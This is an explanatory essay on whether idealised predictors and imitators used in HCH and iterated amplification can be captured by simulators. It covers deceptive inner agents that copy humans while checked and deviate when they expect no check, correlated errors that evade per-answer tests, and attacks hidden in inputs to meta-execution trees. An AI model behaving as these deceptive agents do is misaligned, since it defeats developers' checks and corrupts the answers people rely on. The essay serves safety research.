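The mistake bound still holds when feedback is late, but it is looser because the weights can't change until the feedback arrives. Suppose the developers ask the imitator 1,000 questions at a time and get the human's real answers only at the end of each batch. The mixture's probability for all the true answers in a batch can't be higher than its probability for any one of them. Any batch containing a mistake therefore at least doubles the honest share, so in the running example at most 20 batches can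 contain mistakes. But every answer in those batches could be wrong, which raises the limit from 20 mistakes to 20,000.

In the sealed-room case from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, the feedback may never arrive. If the developers run code that the simulators chose, and that code leads them to stop collecting reports or lets somebody tamper with the reports, the mistake is never counted.

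Some versions of the argument depend on when the simulators intervene. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, imagines a universe called Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence an agent in another universe, Predictoria. They run many simulations from the point of view of important decision makers and intervene right after the decisions. Everything the agent has observed up to the decision fits the simulation hypothesis perfectly, because the simulators haven't yet changed anything. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

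### If the simulators misjudge which questions are checked

The simulators may be wrong about which answers the developers will check. If they wrongly expect a check, they copy the human and do no harm on that question. If they wrongly expect no check, they give a false answer and lose weight. Both errors help the developers, but patient simulators can avoid most errors of the second kind by giving false answers only when they are very sure the developers won't check.

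Simulation hypotheses also differ in their guesses about which questions will be checked, and Bayesian updating favors the ones that guess well. Suppose that only one part in a thousand of the simulation weight gets through the whole record without deviating on a checked question. The odds in favor of simulation then fall from about a million to one to about a thousand to one, and the remaining simulators are good at judging which questions are safe to deviate on. The odds would fall to even only if about one part in a million survived. The developers might not notice the other simulators disappearing, because if a tenth of the weight deviates on a checked question, the mixture still gives the true answer a probability of 0.9.

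Developers can make unchecked questions much harder to guess by using an unpredictable random draw to decide whether to check, and only after the imitator has answered. The simulators can then no longer recognise an unchecked question, so any false answer risks being caught. If developers check one answer in ten, though, a single false answer still goes undetected nine times in ten, so this protection depends on how often they check.

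### If rival simulators want different answers

Competition between simulators doesn't by itself restore the honest answer. Suppose the simulation weight is split equally between a group that wants the harbour route and a group that wants the station route. The mixture then gives each route a probability of about 0.5, whereas the human would favour the harbour route by 0.7 to 0.3, because her opinion still has less than a millionth of the weight.

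Rivalry might discourage simulators from trying to capture predictions, since each can expect less influence. Xu considers 100 equally influential universes with conflicting aims and suggests that each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that each gets a hundredth of the resources on average. The universes do not need to randomize in this way if the imitator draws its answer at random from the mixture. Each can push for its own answer every time, and the imitator will give that answer one time in a hundred.

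The developers are better placed if the imitator always gives its most probable answer and some of the simulators are waiting for a different question. Suppose that simulators in 90 of the 100 universes push for 90 different answers, while those in the other ten don't care about this decision and copy the human to keep their weight. If the human would certainly give one answer, that answer gets a probability of 10 per cent and each of the others gets 1 per cent, so the imitator gives the human's answer. Xu mentions that civilisations with different values will care about different decisions, as a reason to think that rivals will seldom interfere with each other. It is also a reason to expect much of the simulation weight to be on honest predictions for any given question.

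Open conflict would also be visible, because an imitator that normally gives one answer a probability near 1 would suddenly spread its probability over dozens of answers. The developers could treat this as a warning and ask the human. Simulators who foresee that have a motive to cooperate, and Xu suggests that they might do so through acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict what the others would agree to. If they settle on a single answer, the mixture gives it as high a probability as it would with only one group of simulators.

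## Does the argument apply to predictors that could be built?

Simulated civilisations probably can't capture any predictor that people could build, because no real computer could run a universe long enough for life to evolve in it. A weaker version of the worry still applies, because a real predictor might contain a small program that reasons about simulators without running them, or one that has its own goals and no connection with simulators.

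### Penalising slow programs

The simulators depend on the fact that a program's running time doesn't affect its weight in the universal prior. A speed prior penalizes long running times as well as length. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed it in *The Speed Prior* as a new measure of simplicity. In the simplest version, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length and with each doubling of its running time.

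A penalty this mild would change little. If simulating a universe from its beginning takes 10¹²⁰ steps, or about 2³⁹⁹, the program loses 399 bits. A description of one person's brain and room would be far longer than that, so predicting her by simulating the whole universe still takes fewer bits in total. The honest hypothesis therefore incurs the penalty too, and the odds depend on how much longer the simulators' program runs. If it takes a thousand times as long, the simulators lose 10 more bits than the honest hypothesis, and if it takes a trillion times as long, they lose 40 more. Xu's and Christiano's estimates for the simulators also depended on a few dozen bits, so the penalty could change which hypothesis is favored but wouldn't decide the question by itself.

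A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a stronger restriction, an inductor that considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain number of steps. The mistake bound still holds relative to any program within those limits, and no program that simulates a universe would finish in time. Another commenter pointed out that the time limit also rules out simulations of our own universe, and with them the short form of the honest hypothesis, so the inductor would have to find a program that predicts the human by shortcuts. This commenter thought the search might turn up a more efficient learning algorithm with its own prior and perhaps its own goals, which could wait any length of time before making a false prediction. The first commenter relied on the mistake bound to exclude this, but it can't, because it limits how many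 mistakes occur and not when they occur.

Taylor had a different reason to doubt that a speed prior would help. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a hypothesis can reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be a copy, much as Taylor did when writing the post, without simulating the aliens or their copies of Earth. The program might only need to state some physical laws and run a good general reasoner on them, so it could be both short and fast.

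One commenter was not convinced, and asked whether the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know which output they would choose. The commenter also asked why an Earth under alien control would get more weight than an uncontrolled one, unless the many possible copies count together.

The doubt about outputs is serious. To push the transit decision towards the station route, a program has to work out that the simulators want that route, which it can't infer from general reasoning about simulators. It might infer that most simulators want more influence over our world, and that could be enough to choose an answer when the question is whether to run a certain piece of code. Abstract reasoning therefore seems most dangerous on questions where control is openly at stake.

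Taylor also reports Christiano's remark that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A network shares weights when it uses the same learned numbers at many points in its computation. The Game of Life applies one rule to every cell at every step, so a network that shares weights has to learn the rule only once. Running a million cells for a thousand steps takes a billion updates, and a network without weight sharing would need separate parameters for each update. By comparison, the simple speed prior penalizes a billion steps by only 30 bits.

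Many of the most useful networks do share weights. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across an image, and Taylor noted that a large enough convolutional network could simulate the Game of Life. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text. Taylor suggested looking for a version of Christiano's argument that covers networks that share weights, but did not offer one.

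### Strong enough to steer the predictor

*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* questions whether the story is consistent. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, however long it runs. The simulators live inside programs, so they can't calculate it either, and they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study a computable approximation, which differs from the prior they influence.

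Suppose the simulators find a universe where people use such an approximation. Their simulation of it then contains a predictor that runs many programs, including the simulators' own universe. This inner copy runs much more slowly than the original, because the computer also has to run irrelevant galaxies and rival programs. By the time the inner copy reaches the moment when the predictor reads an answer, that moment is far in the simulators' past, and they can't change what they wrote. The post's author accepts that the simulators might reason ahead instead of waiting for the simulation, but expects this to be hard over such long periods.

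A predictor that people use in practice would also favour fast programs, because simulating a universe takes too long. The simulators could therefore compute such a predictor, but they wouldn't have much weight in it. They could influence the universal prior, but they couldn't compute it. The author suspects that the obstacle is more general, because if one program in a search can work out the result of the entire search, the other programs are unnecessary.

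The main reply in the comments was that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so a program inside a predictor might do the predictor's job with much less computation. The commenter compared such a program to one of ten expert advisers to a government, who can guess what makes officials trust an adviser and exploit it without building copies of the government and her nine colleagues. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same. The first commenter answered that the adviser who is best at this will win.

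The reply concedes that a predictor making the best possible use of its computing power shouldn't have this problem, because no hypothesis inside it could predict as well with less. But the algorithms people build usually don't use their computing power that well.

The post's author and the commenter then discussed whether theorists can treat the simulators' approximation as exact. The author compared the problem to modelling air flow around an aeroplane wing. A thin layer of air next to the wing behaves differently from the rest, and a model without this layer gets even the large effects wrong. Approximation might be just as important here. The simulators' approximate prior would contain simulators with a cruder approximation, who would study simulators with a still cruder one, and the author had no idea where the series leads. The commenter agreed that this was the central question, but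 pointed out that a chess program can treat moves deep in its search as random and still play well. The commenter thought the simulators' errors were probably harmless in the same way, but was not very confident.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a predictor that people could build. Such a predictor is computable, so simulators in a big enough universe could work out exactly what it does, but the predictor may be unable to run them. Another commenter calls a program "poisoned" if it simulates a universe whose inhabitants choose the output. Such programs add nothing to any approximation we could calculate, because we can't run them to the end. The same commenter thought Christiano was right about predictors with far more computing power. For ordinary predictors, the remaining danger is an efficient program inside an inefficient learner.

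### Is the inductor simply right?

Wyeth used to reject the argument for another reason. He thought the universal prior was a correct basis for reasoning, so if it assigns significant probability to simulators interfering, we should too. We would then treat the inductor's predictions as a warning rather than the result of an attack.

He partly gave this up after conversations with several researchers, including Kosoy, at a conference on agent foundations. An ordinary inductor doesn't start from the assumption that it is running on a computer, so it can't make the anthropic update itself. Part of the probability it assigns to simulators therefore comes from leaving out something its developers know.

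One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could defeat the simulators by refusing to act as they want, which would remove their reason to simulate it. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation to decide anything, and those beliefs come from the same prior. An imitator in HCH couldn't use this defence anyway, because it outputs probabilities for what the human will say and has no decision of its own to make.

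Wyeth still sees many obstacles for the simulators' universe. It needs a short description, and intelligent life has to evolve in it. If the program instead contained a ready-made definition of intelligence, a simpler program could use that definition to point at our decision makers directly. Life probably has to appear quickly, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits, a point he credits to the researcher Abram Demski. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have plenty of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they can't easily predict.

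Even then, the simulators' influence declines. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time because there are only so many short descriptions. Each such moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, although Wyeth thinks the fear of interference could last for many years. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

### A direct case for imitation

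In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, easy to tell apart from a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome must carefully justify every step.

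This puts the burden of proof in a reasonable place, but it doesn't exclude captured predictions. Simulators who copy the human on every checked question also pass every imitation test the developers have run. The claim is also about extinction, but a false construction estimate in a transit report would be a captured prediction even though nobody would die from it.

The argument is also weaker for systems that can do more than a person. One critic objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from history what people would do if they could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that imitation may not keep a system at human level. Developers train today's imitators on text from almost everyone instead of one individual, and add tools and fast search, so the resulting systems may plan better and act faster than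 any person. HCH is modeled on a single person, but its purpose is to exceed what she could do alone.

### The "Cartesian Demon" argument

Cohen and Hutter also set out to refute six arguments for danger, including Christiano's. They call his the Cartesian Demon argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might have arranged everything he observed. They note that Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will end up creating.

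Cohen and Hutter accept the starting point of Christiano's argument, that a good imitator gives weight to many complex models and concentrates on those that fit past observations. Christiano then says that in some of these models, intelligent beings broadcast the observations in case a predictor is simulating the beings. Cohen and Hutter agree that the idea is coherent, but think such models have very little weight. One reason is that the beings have to choose which data to broadcast, perhaps by picking at random from all the important and exploitable worlds, and happen to pick ours.

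The beings also need a motive. In Christiano's account, broadcasting could take few resources, and a well-timed mistake could lead people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. Cohen and Hutter find the scheme rather impractical and its payoff extremely abstract. The beings would have to not care how many resources it used, that it would probably fail, or that they could never check whether it had worked.

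The main disagreement is about simplicity. Christiano thinks the predictor should take the beings seriously because "intelligent beings promoting their interests" is a simple concept. Cohen and Hutter propose a rival hypothesis without the beings, in which the data are just a sample from the important and exploitable worlds. They ask why the predictor shouldn't describe that set of worlds directly if the beings can describe it. They deny that the predictor would believe in the beings, though they don't dispute the argument's final step, that a predictor which did believe in them would repeat their mistakes.

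The rival hypothesis contains no one who could deviate, so it is an honest hypothesis that benefits from the anthropic update. Let D be the number of bits it takes to define an important and exploitable world directly, and let A be the number it takes to specify the simulators, as before. If both hypotheses then pay the same amount to pick out our world and the human in it,

weight of simulation hypothesis ÷ weight of rival hypothesis = 2^(D − A).

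Cohen and Hutter's rebuttal works if D is smaller than A. For it to work on Xu's figure of 128 bits for A, somebody would have to define an important, exploitable decision in less than 16 bytes. On Christiano's guess of 20 to 30 bits, the definition would have to fit into about three characters. That looks very hard. Christiano has made essentially this reply in discussion, arguing that the simulators can focus on important decisions without anyone specifying what "important" means, because they work it out for themselves.

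However, the figures for A may be far too low. In an exchange with Christiano, Cohen argued that the simulators can't know which events in their universe the program will output. If that depends on 80 instructions with three equally likely settings each, a guess is right with probability 3⁻⁸⁰, which adds about 127 bits, and greater intelligence can't improve the odds. Christiano answered that the simulators can ignore the settings they can't control and write to many of the others at once. Cohen also objected that Christiano's story repeatedly needs the simulators to act on a coin toss where sensible agents wouldn't. Each coin toss adds only a few bits, but he thought the story relied mainly on their combined effect.

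Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings were the simplest explanation, we ought to believe that something like a demon has been feeding us our observations. Wyeth's change of mind suggests that we don't need the beings to explain where our data come from, because we know that brains and computers do our predicting, but that an ordinary inductor might need them.

So the rebuttal doesn't rule out capture, even for the ideal inductor. It does show that other programs can use the anthropic update too, and that the simulators win only if a short program can produce the concept of an important decision in fewer bits than another program needs to state it directly. Neither side has a way to measure this.

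### Planners simpler than people

An imitator could also go wrong without any simulators. In 2019 David Krueger, an AI researcher, pointed out that human decisions involve planning. A flexible learner that prefers simple models should therefore learn something like a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. A person plans over a limited period and wants a limited amount of most things. The learner might infer a similar planner without those limits, and such a planner would have reason to seek power. Krueger said he was very uncertain how much this mattered.

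Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry is that doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data. No human has ever planned so thoroughly that they took over the world to make sure they finished a task, and even a writer who agonises over a paper for hours is easy to tell apart from someone who would. A model that planned like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. If a slightly different model fits the data better, an advanced learner should find it.

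How well this reply works depends on the questions in the training data. Suppose the human spends ten minutes on each answer and then stops, while a simpler planner would continue indefinitely if it could. Both would summarise a document in the same way. But if asked whether they need more time, more computers or access to the transit authority's accounts, the human would usually answer no and the planner would answer yes. If the data contain enough such questions, the planner soon loses its weight. If they contain none, the data don't distinguish the two, and the planner keeps whatever advantage its simplicity gave it.

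### Agents inside a network

A planner that knows about training is a harder case. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it "deceptive alignment". A network might contain an agent that has its own goal, imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues the goal afterwards. Such an agent resembles the efficient inner program that the objections about computing requirements did not rule out, and it behaves like a patient simulator.

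Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve systems that learn from rewards, and they give two reasons to doubt that the same would happen in an imitator. First, any agent inside the network would exist only because it helps the network predict, and for that it does not need to believe that the world continues after the current computation. Second, a model of how its outputs affect the Earth would add complexity without improving its predictions. They use a similar argument against an older worry of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the part of a predictor that directs its attention might try to take over the world in order to predict better.

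The argument assumes that the agent never sees its outputs affect anything outside the network. This assumption is less likely to hold in iterated amplification, because a model's answers go into the notes that a person or another copy of the model reads before answering. Later inputs would therefore contain traces of the model's earlier outputs.

Their other reason is that training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to make the right answers more probable, which should gradually put a deceptive agent's parameters to better use. Part of a deceptive network must calculate what the human would do, and during training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve the result, which Cohen and Hutter remark "a rock could do." The agent can't prevent its parameters from being repurposed, because it can only approve or refuse, and refusing would expose it.

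Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, and weight sharing complicates it. If the agent and the part that imitates the human use the same parameters, training would tend to preserve them because the imitation depends on them. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent's separate abilities would still decay. For example, a network that learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings would get worse at identifying the artists if its developers kept training it only on pictures. This tendency seems plausible, but their answer doesn't give a rate of decay, and it doesn't apply to the ideal inductor, whose programs never change.

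### When does copying turn into something else?

Kosoy gave a reason in 2022 to expect agents like this in sufficiently advanced imitators. Another participant had opened the discussion by distinguishing systems that plan well because they copy people who plan from systems that copy people well because something inside them is optimising for that. The participant thought existing language models strongly resembled the first kind, because it was much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate human planning than by giving them a prediction task that required it. The participant considered each stronger model with this property weak evidence that the change to the second kind would come later.

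Kosoy assumes that the imitator works roughly like Bayesian inference, with a preference for simple hypotheses and a limit on computation, and she believes this is true of transformers. In her account, existing networks were too small to contain a model of a whole human brain. As networks grow, such a model will fit, but it will have little weight because a brain takes so many bits to describe.

A sophisticated reasoner could do better by using the rest of the world as evidence. Brains are complex but not random, so someone who understood evolution and human history could infer a good deal about them and would have less left to specify. The imitator can't easily do this, because a full model of the world that includes brains would take too much computation and need complex bridge rules. It may therefore favour a hypothesis that is a better reasoner than the imitator. Kosoy expects this reasoner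 to be an agent with goals, because in her theories reasoning this well can't be fully separated from pursuing goals.

She concludes that the change should come before an AI succeeds at any task that needs reasoning at least as sophisticated as inferring the properties of human brains from their wider context. She could not turn this threshold into a concrete milestone, but found it very believable that the language models of 2022 had not reached it. This offers little reassurance about the much stronger models of 2026. The threshold is also relevant to how large the steps of amplification should be.

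Another participant thought that favouring fast computation would make Kosoy's inner reasoners less likely. They argued that many simple methods can make good predictions with a lot of computation, but few can do so with little, and an inner reasoner has to run inside the network every time the network answers. Kosoy replied that an agent would add little to the computation already needed to imitate a brain, so only an extreme speed penalty would exclude it, and a penalty that severe might stop the network from learning or from coping with new situations. A third participant added that the penalties developers commonly use in training favour simplicity more than speed.

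Cohen and Hutter's confidence and Kosoy's concern both rest on assumptions about systems that did not exist when they wrote. Cohen and Hutter expect a good learner to find the honest hypothesis because it fits best, while Kosoy expects a more capable reasoner to fit just as well and take fewer bits to describe. Their disagreement might matter less for an imitator that sometimes defers to the real human. The imitator Cohen and colleagues designed does this, but less and less often as it learns.

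No one in these debates reports a captured prediction in a real system, or an experiment that tried to produce one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies a different failure that affects systems closer to those in use. It describes leading language models as agents that developers train with rewards, while penalising them for straying too far from a purely predictive model. It identifies a weakness in this safeguard when the predictive model is Bayesian. Even if pure imitation is as safe as Cohen and Hutter believe, their argument for its safety doesn't cover a system that developers later train with rewards.

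## What happens when many predicted answers are combined in a tree?

A tree of predicted answers can behave quite differently from a tree of real ones, even if the imitator predicts each answer as well as its information allows. Jessica Taylor showed why in an analysis of how well an AI system could predict HCH. The difference doesn't depend on simulators, although they could exploit it.

Taylor starts from favourable assumptions. The imitator has a collection of hypotheses about the human, which Taylor calls experts. One of them is correct, but the imitator doesn't know which. Each expert assigns a probability to every complete set of answers the human might give, so it also covers how her answers to different questions are related. Where the experts disagree about a question, the imitator flags it as uncertain and the developers ask the human. (The number of queries this takes is a separate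 problem.) The developers search for such questions until they find no more, then freeze the imitator. On any single question, its probabilities should then be within a small margin ε of the correct expert's.

Let g be any procedure, such as HCH, that asks a person many questions and computes something from her answers. Running g on the real human gives g(H), and running it on the imitator gives g(Ĥ). These can differ a lot however small ε is, so computing g(Ĥ), the obvious way to predict g(H), can give a poor prediction.

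### Two answers that always add up to one

Taylor's example uses only two questions, a and b. The human answers 0 to one and 1 to the other, and the AI system can predict this but not which question gets which answer. Its best prediction for either question alone is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose g gets an answer to each question and adds the two. When the imitator supplies the answers, it samples each one independently.

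| Answer to a | Answer to b | Sum | Probability with the real human | Probability with two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The real sum is always 1. The predicted sum is 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25, so half the time g(Ĥ) gives a total that the AI system has enough information to rule out. Neither prediction is wrong by itself, but drawing them separately discards the correlation between the answers, namely that one must be 1 if the other is 0.

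The predicted sum is still right on average, but that doesn't make a larger computation reliable. With 100 such pairs, the real total is always 100, while the predicted total has a standard deviation of about 7 and is exactly 100 only about 6 per cent of the time.

A person's answers to different questions are often correlated because they depend on the same underlying opinion. Suppose the imitator is 70 per cent sure that the human counts disruption to residents as a cost, and ten copies in the transit tree must each decide whether to include it. The real human would include it in all ten reports or in none. If the imitator makes each prediction independently, all ten agree only about 3 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the copy above them adds up estimates that rest on different assumptions, and a short report may not reveal this.

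### Correlations that no single question can test

Using the correct expert's full model of the human, including the correlations between her answers, could fix this, but the imitator would first have to find out which expert is correct, and it can't do that from single questions. A rival expert might assign the same probabilities as the correct one to her answers about a and about b, but treat the two answers as independent. Both experts give a probability of 0.5 to whatever she says about a, so her answer doesn't change the odds between them.

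Asking her both a and b would help distinguish the correct expert from its rival. If she answers 0 and then 1, the odds double in favour of the correct expert, which gave that pair a probability of 0.5 while the rival gave it 0.25. But once she has answered both questions, nobody needs to predict her answers. The correlations matter for the many questions in the tree that she is never asked, and an expert can be right about every correlation the developers test and still be wrong about the rest.

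A hostile expert could do more harm by inventing correlations than by ignoring them. Suppose a tree divides a safety review into 101 parts and follows the majority verdict. If the human misjudges each part with probability 0.05 and her mistakes are independent, a wrong majority is practically impossible. A hostile expert could keep the error rate at 0.05 for every part but make all the mistakes happen together. It would pass any test on a single part, but a tree that used its correlated predictions would reach the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time.

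Testing pairs of answers would expose this expert, but a subtler one could pass those tests too. For example, an expert could predict three yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, so that the number of yeses is always even. Any two of the answers would look independent, and only a test of all three could reveal the pattern. With 1,000 answers, a test of any 999 would miss the same pattern. This is an extreme case, because few real decisions depend on whether a count is odd or even, but it shows that passing tests on smaller groups of answers doesn't guarantee that the whole tree is safe.

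Taylor therefore gave up on using untrusted experts to predict large computations made of calls to the real human, including HCH itself. Asking the human several questions at a time takes more of her time and achieves little when the result depends on correlations among a great many answers. A simulation hypothesis could change the result without giving any single answer an unusual probability, just by controlling which ordinary answers occur together. Developers who checked one answer per tree would never notice this.

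### A tree of slightly different clones

Taylor thought g(Ĥ) could still be useful if developers think of it as a collaboration among many "clones" of one person rather than as a prediction of HCH. For each call, the AI system samples one of the versions of her that it considers possible, so the clones differ slightly wherever it is unsure about her.

Taylor illustrates this with a man called Bob, whose favourite colour the AI system doesn't know. Suppose g queries Bob twice for his favourite colour and checks whether the answers match. The real Bob would give the same answer both times, but if the AI system gives blue and green equal probability, two clones disagree half the time. Taylor found this strange but saw no serious difficulty for most uses of HCH, since a person should be able to work with clones who have slightly different personalities. The differences stay slight only if the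 AI system knows a lot about the person. Where a shared opinion matters, the copy at the top could state it in the question, for example by telling all ten helpers to count disruption as a drawback.

Christiano confirmed to Taylor that he was optimistic about trees of clones and pessimistic about predicting HCH with its correlations. The clone tree has the advantage of drawing each answer separately, so the correlations inside a hypothesis never enter the computation and a hostile expert gains nothing by arranging them. The tree relies only on the probabilities of single answers, which developers can test. But the result is no longer HCH, so reasons to trust HCH's answers may not apply to the clones' answers.

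Separate draws also change how false answers are distributed. Suppose simulation hypotheses hold 1 per cent of the imitator's weight, and a tree contains 1,000 questions for which they predict false answers. If the imitator picked one hypothesis for the whole tree, there would be a 1 per cent chance that every answer was false. With separate draws, at least one false answer is almost certain, but on average there are only ten. Whether ten false answers ruin the result depends on where they fall and how the tree combines them. Taylor mentions that sampling several answers and taking a majority vote can reduce such local errors.

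Small errors can add up in a tree. If each of n answers is within ε of the right probabilities, the tree's final result may be off by as much as n × ε. At ε = 0.01, that allows an error of 0.11 for the eleven nodes of the small transit tree. For a tree of 100 nodes the limit reaches 1, the largest error possible, so it guarantees nothing. The same ε also allows a disastrous answer one time in a hundred on a question where the human would never give it.

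Christiano suggested a stricter rule to Taylor for rare bad answers. For each possible answer, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any credible expert gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the correct expert is among the credible ones and the experts nearly agree overall, no answer becomes much more likely than the correct expert predicts. Suppose the correct expert gives a disastrous answer a probability of one in a million on each question, while a rival gives it one in a thousand. An imitator that averaged the two would produce about five disasters in a tree of 10,000 answers. Under Christiano's rule, the whole tree would have about a 1 per cent chance of producing any. But the rule helps against capture only while the honest hypothesis remains credible. An imitator that ignored every expert with less than a thousandth of the weight would ignore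 the honest hypothesis in the earlier example, where simulation was ahead by a million to one.

Taylor later added a note calling the basic picture of accuracy to within ε "pretty sketchy". The argument assumes that one expert makes the best possible use of the evidence, and no reasoner with limited computing power can do that on every question. An adversarial expert could use its computation on a few kinds of question and predict those extremely well. If it gives the human's actual answers to arithmetic questions a probability of 0.99, and a sound all-round expert gives them 0.9, then 100 such questions move the odds by a factor of about 14,000 in its favour. An imitator that uses those questions to choose its experts may discard the all-round expert before it reaches the questions that matter. Taylor didn't know what kind of analysis could restore the guarantee. Without that guarantee,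 even a single clone may not be close to the human.

### Small steps that add up to any program

Even if every clone behaves as the human would, the human herself may have weaknesses. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. A clever argument might persuade the human to sabotage the work, and the same argument would probably persuade her copies, so asking more of them wouldn't help.

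As a defence, Christiano proposes breaking the input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. In a procedure he calls meta-execution, each node sees only a short text with pointers to other pieces, and can ask questions about those pieces without reading them. For instance, if the human would fail whenever she read a certain phrase, the tree could give each word to a different copy of her and work out what the phrase means without showing any copy the whole phrase.

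The defence depends on subquestions being simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up when the human picks questions at random. Half the time, the human does this by picking a random question and then one of its subquestions, so a subquestion that could have come from many questions comes up more often. For example, "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent question to be simpler than the parent.

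Christiano thinks developers could test whether the simplest questions are safe. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and some deliberate searching for attacks would make the test stronger. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contained no attack, but not 10³⁰. This is his judgement about a careful, well-briefed person, and he reports no such search.

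Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the prize money in *Prize for probable problems* for arguing that a tree can remain vulnerable even if no node is. His argument concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, one at a time. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate any such machine, and so can run any program given enough time and memory. Langlois pointed out that meta-execution is Turing complete, because one pointer could lead to the contents of the tape and another to the machine's current position.

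At one step, a node might ask what the machine should do when it reads a 1 in state 3. A helper answers that it should write 0, move right and enter state 5. Nothing in this exchange could corrupt anyone, and the helper has no reason to refuse. After billions of such exchanges, the tree has run a program that none of its nodes has seen, and whoever wrote the input may have chosen what the program does.

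Meta-execution can run any program with a suitable set of nodes, but this doesn't prove that a particular tree will run whatever program an attacker hides in its input. Langlois is concerned because systems often turn out to be Turing complete when nobody intended it. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of such systems, describes this as extremely common in complex software and a frequent source of security problems. Langlois's closest comparison is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program makes it run fragments of its existing code in a new order. Langlois suspects that any tree useful for answering general questions will be open to something similar. A limit on time or memory wouldn't solve the problem, since a harmful program may fit within the limit.

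William Saunders, another researcher, suggested that developers might have to accept that the tree is Turing complete and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find. But showing each node very little, which protects the node, may make the tree as a whole less secure because harmful inputs may also be harder to recognise. A person who read a whole document might notice that it was a program in disguise, but a person who sees only one symbol of it can't.

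Christiano said he gave the award because the argument suggests that protecting the tree is harder than people might think. His direct reply to Langlois in the thread was about a separate criticism of distillation. He has since accepted that meta-execution can't protect the tree on its own, though he still thinks the basic approach is plausible.

*Universality and security amplification* also concedes that a group of cooperative agents need not itself be cooperative. Patterns that spread through the group may come to pursue goals of their own. The group may also start a harmful search by accident. For example, one node may ask what the user wants and get a description of the user's values, while another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions are reasonable, but together they make the tree optimise for a description that may be wrong. Christiano thinks good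 sense won't be enough to prevent this. The human would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble and avoid them, and Christiano expects this to require progress in theory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same objection by comparing the tree to a room full of good people who operate a Turing machine without understanding what it computes, so their goodness has no effect on the result. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation, but argued that harmful behaviour has to come from some specific optimisation in the system. His plan is to start with agents that do no harmful optimisation, and to combine them only in ways that add ability without introducing it. That answers the claim that trees must go wrong, but the plan still needs a way to tell which combinations are safe.

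Developers can't just forbid the tree from running arbitrary programs, because Christiano wants it to be universal, meaning that enough small steps can add up to reasoning of any sophistication. Langlois regards the ability to run arbitrary programs as a weakness, but it is close to the ability that makes HCH worth building. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes a stronger condition, under which the tree would be better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets this condition. A tree that met it could understand a program well enough to judge whether to trust its output. This is hardest when the program waits to act on a plan, as the patient simulators do, because the tree would have to know about the plan before it shows up in any of the program's answers.

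## How do errors grow over rounds of amplification and distillation?

Errors grow over the rounds unless each round removes them faster than the next multiplies them. Each distilled model serves as every helper in the next tree, so a fault in it appears in many places at once, and the next model learns from that tree's output.

### A failure rate for each round

Suppose round i spoils the system with probability p(i), given that the earlier rounds went well. The chance that the system is still sound after n rounds is

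(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)).

If every p(i) is 1 per cent, this chance is about 90 per cent after 10 rounds and 37 per cent after 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. It can stay above zero over unlimited rounds only if the sum p(1) + p(2) + … is finite. If p(i) is 1 per cent divided by i², the sum is about 1.6 per cent and the system has a 98 per cent chance of never failing. If p(i) is 1 per cent divided by i, the sum grows without limit and the system is certain to fail eventually, but the sum grows so slowly that the system still has an 87 per cent chance of being sound after a million rounds. Developers might not need many rounds, because with ten helpers per person, A(12) already imitates a tree of more than a hundred billion people. In practice, they need the sum to be small over the rounds they run.

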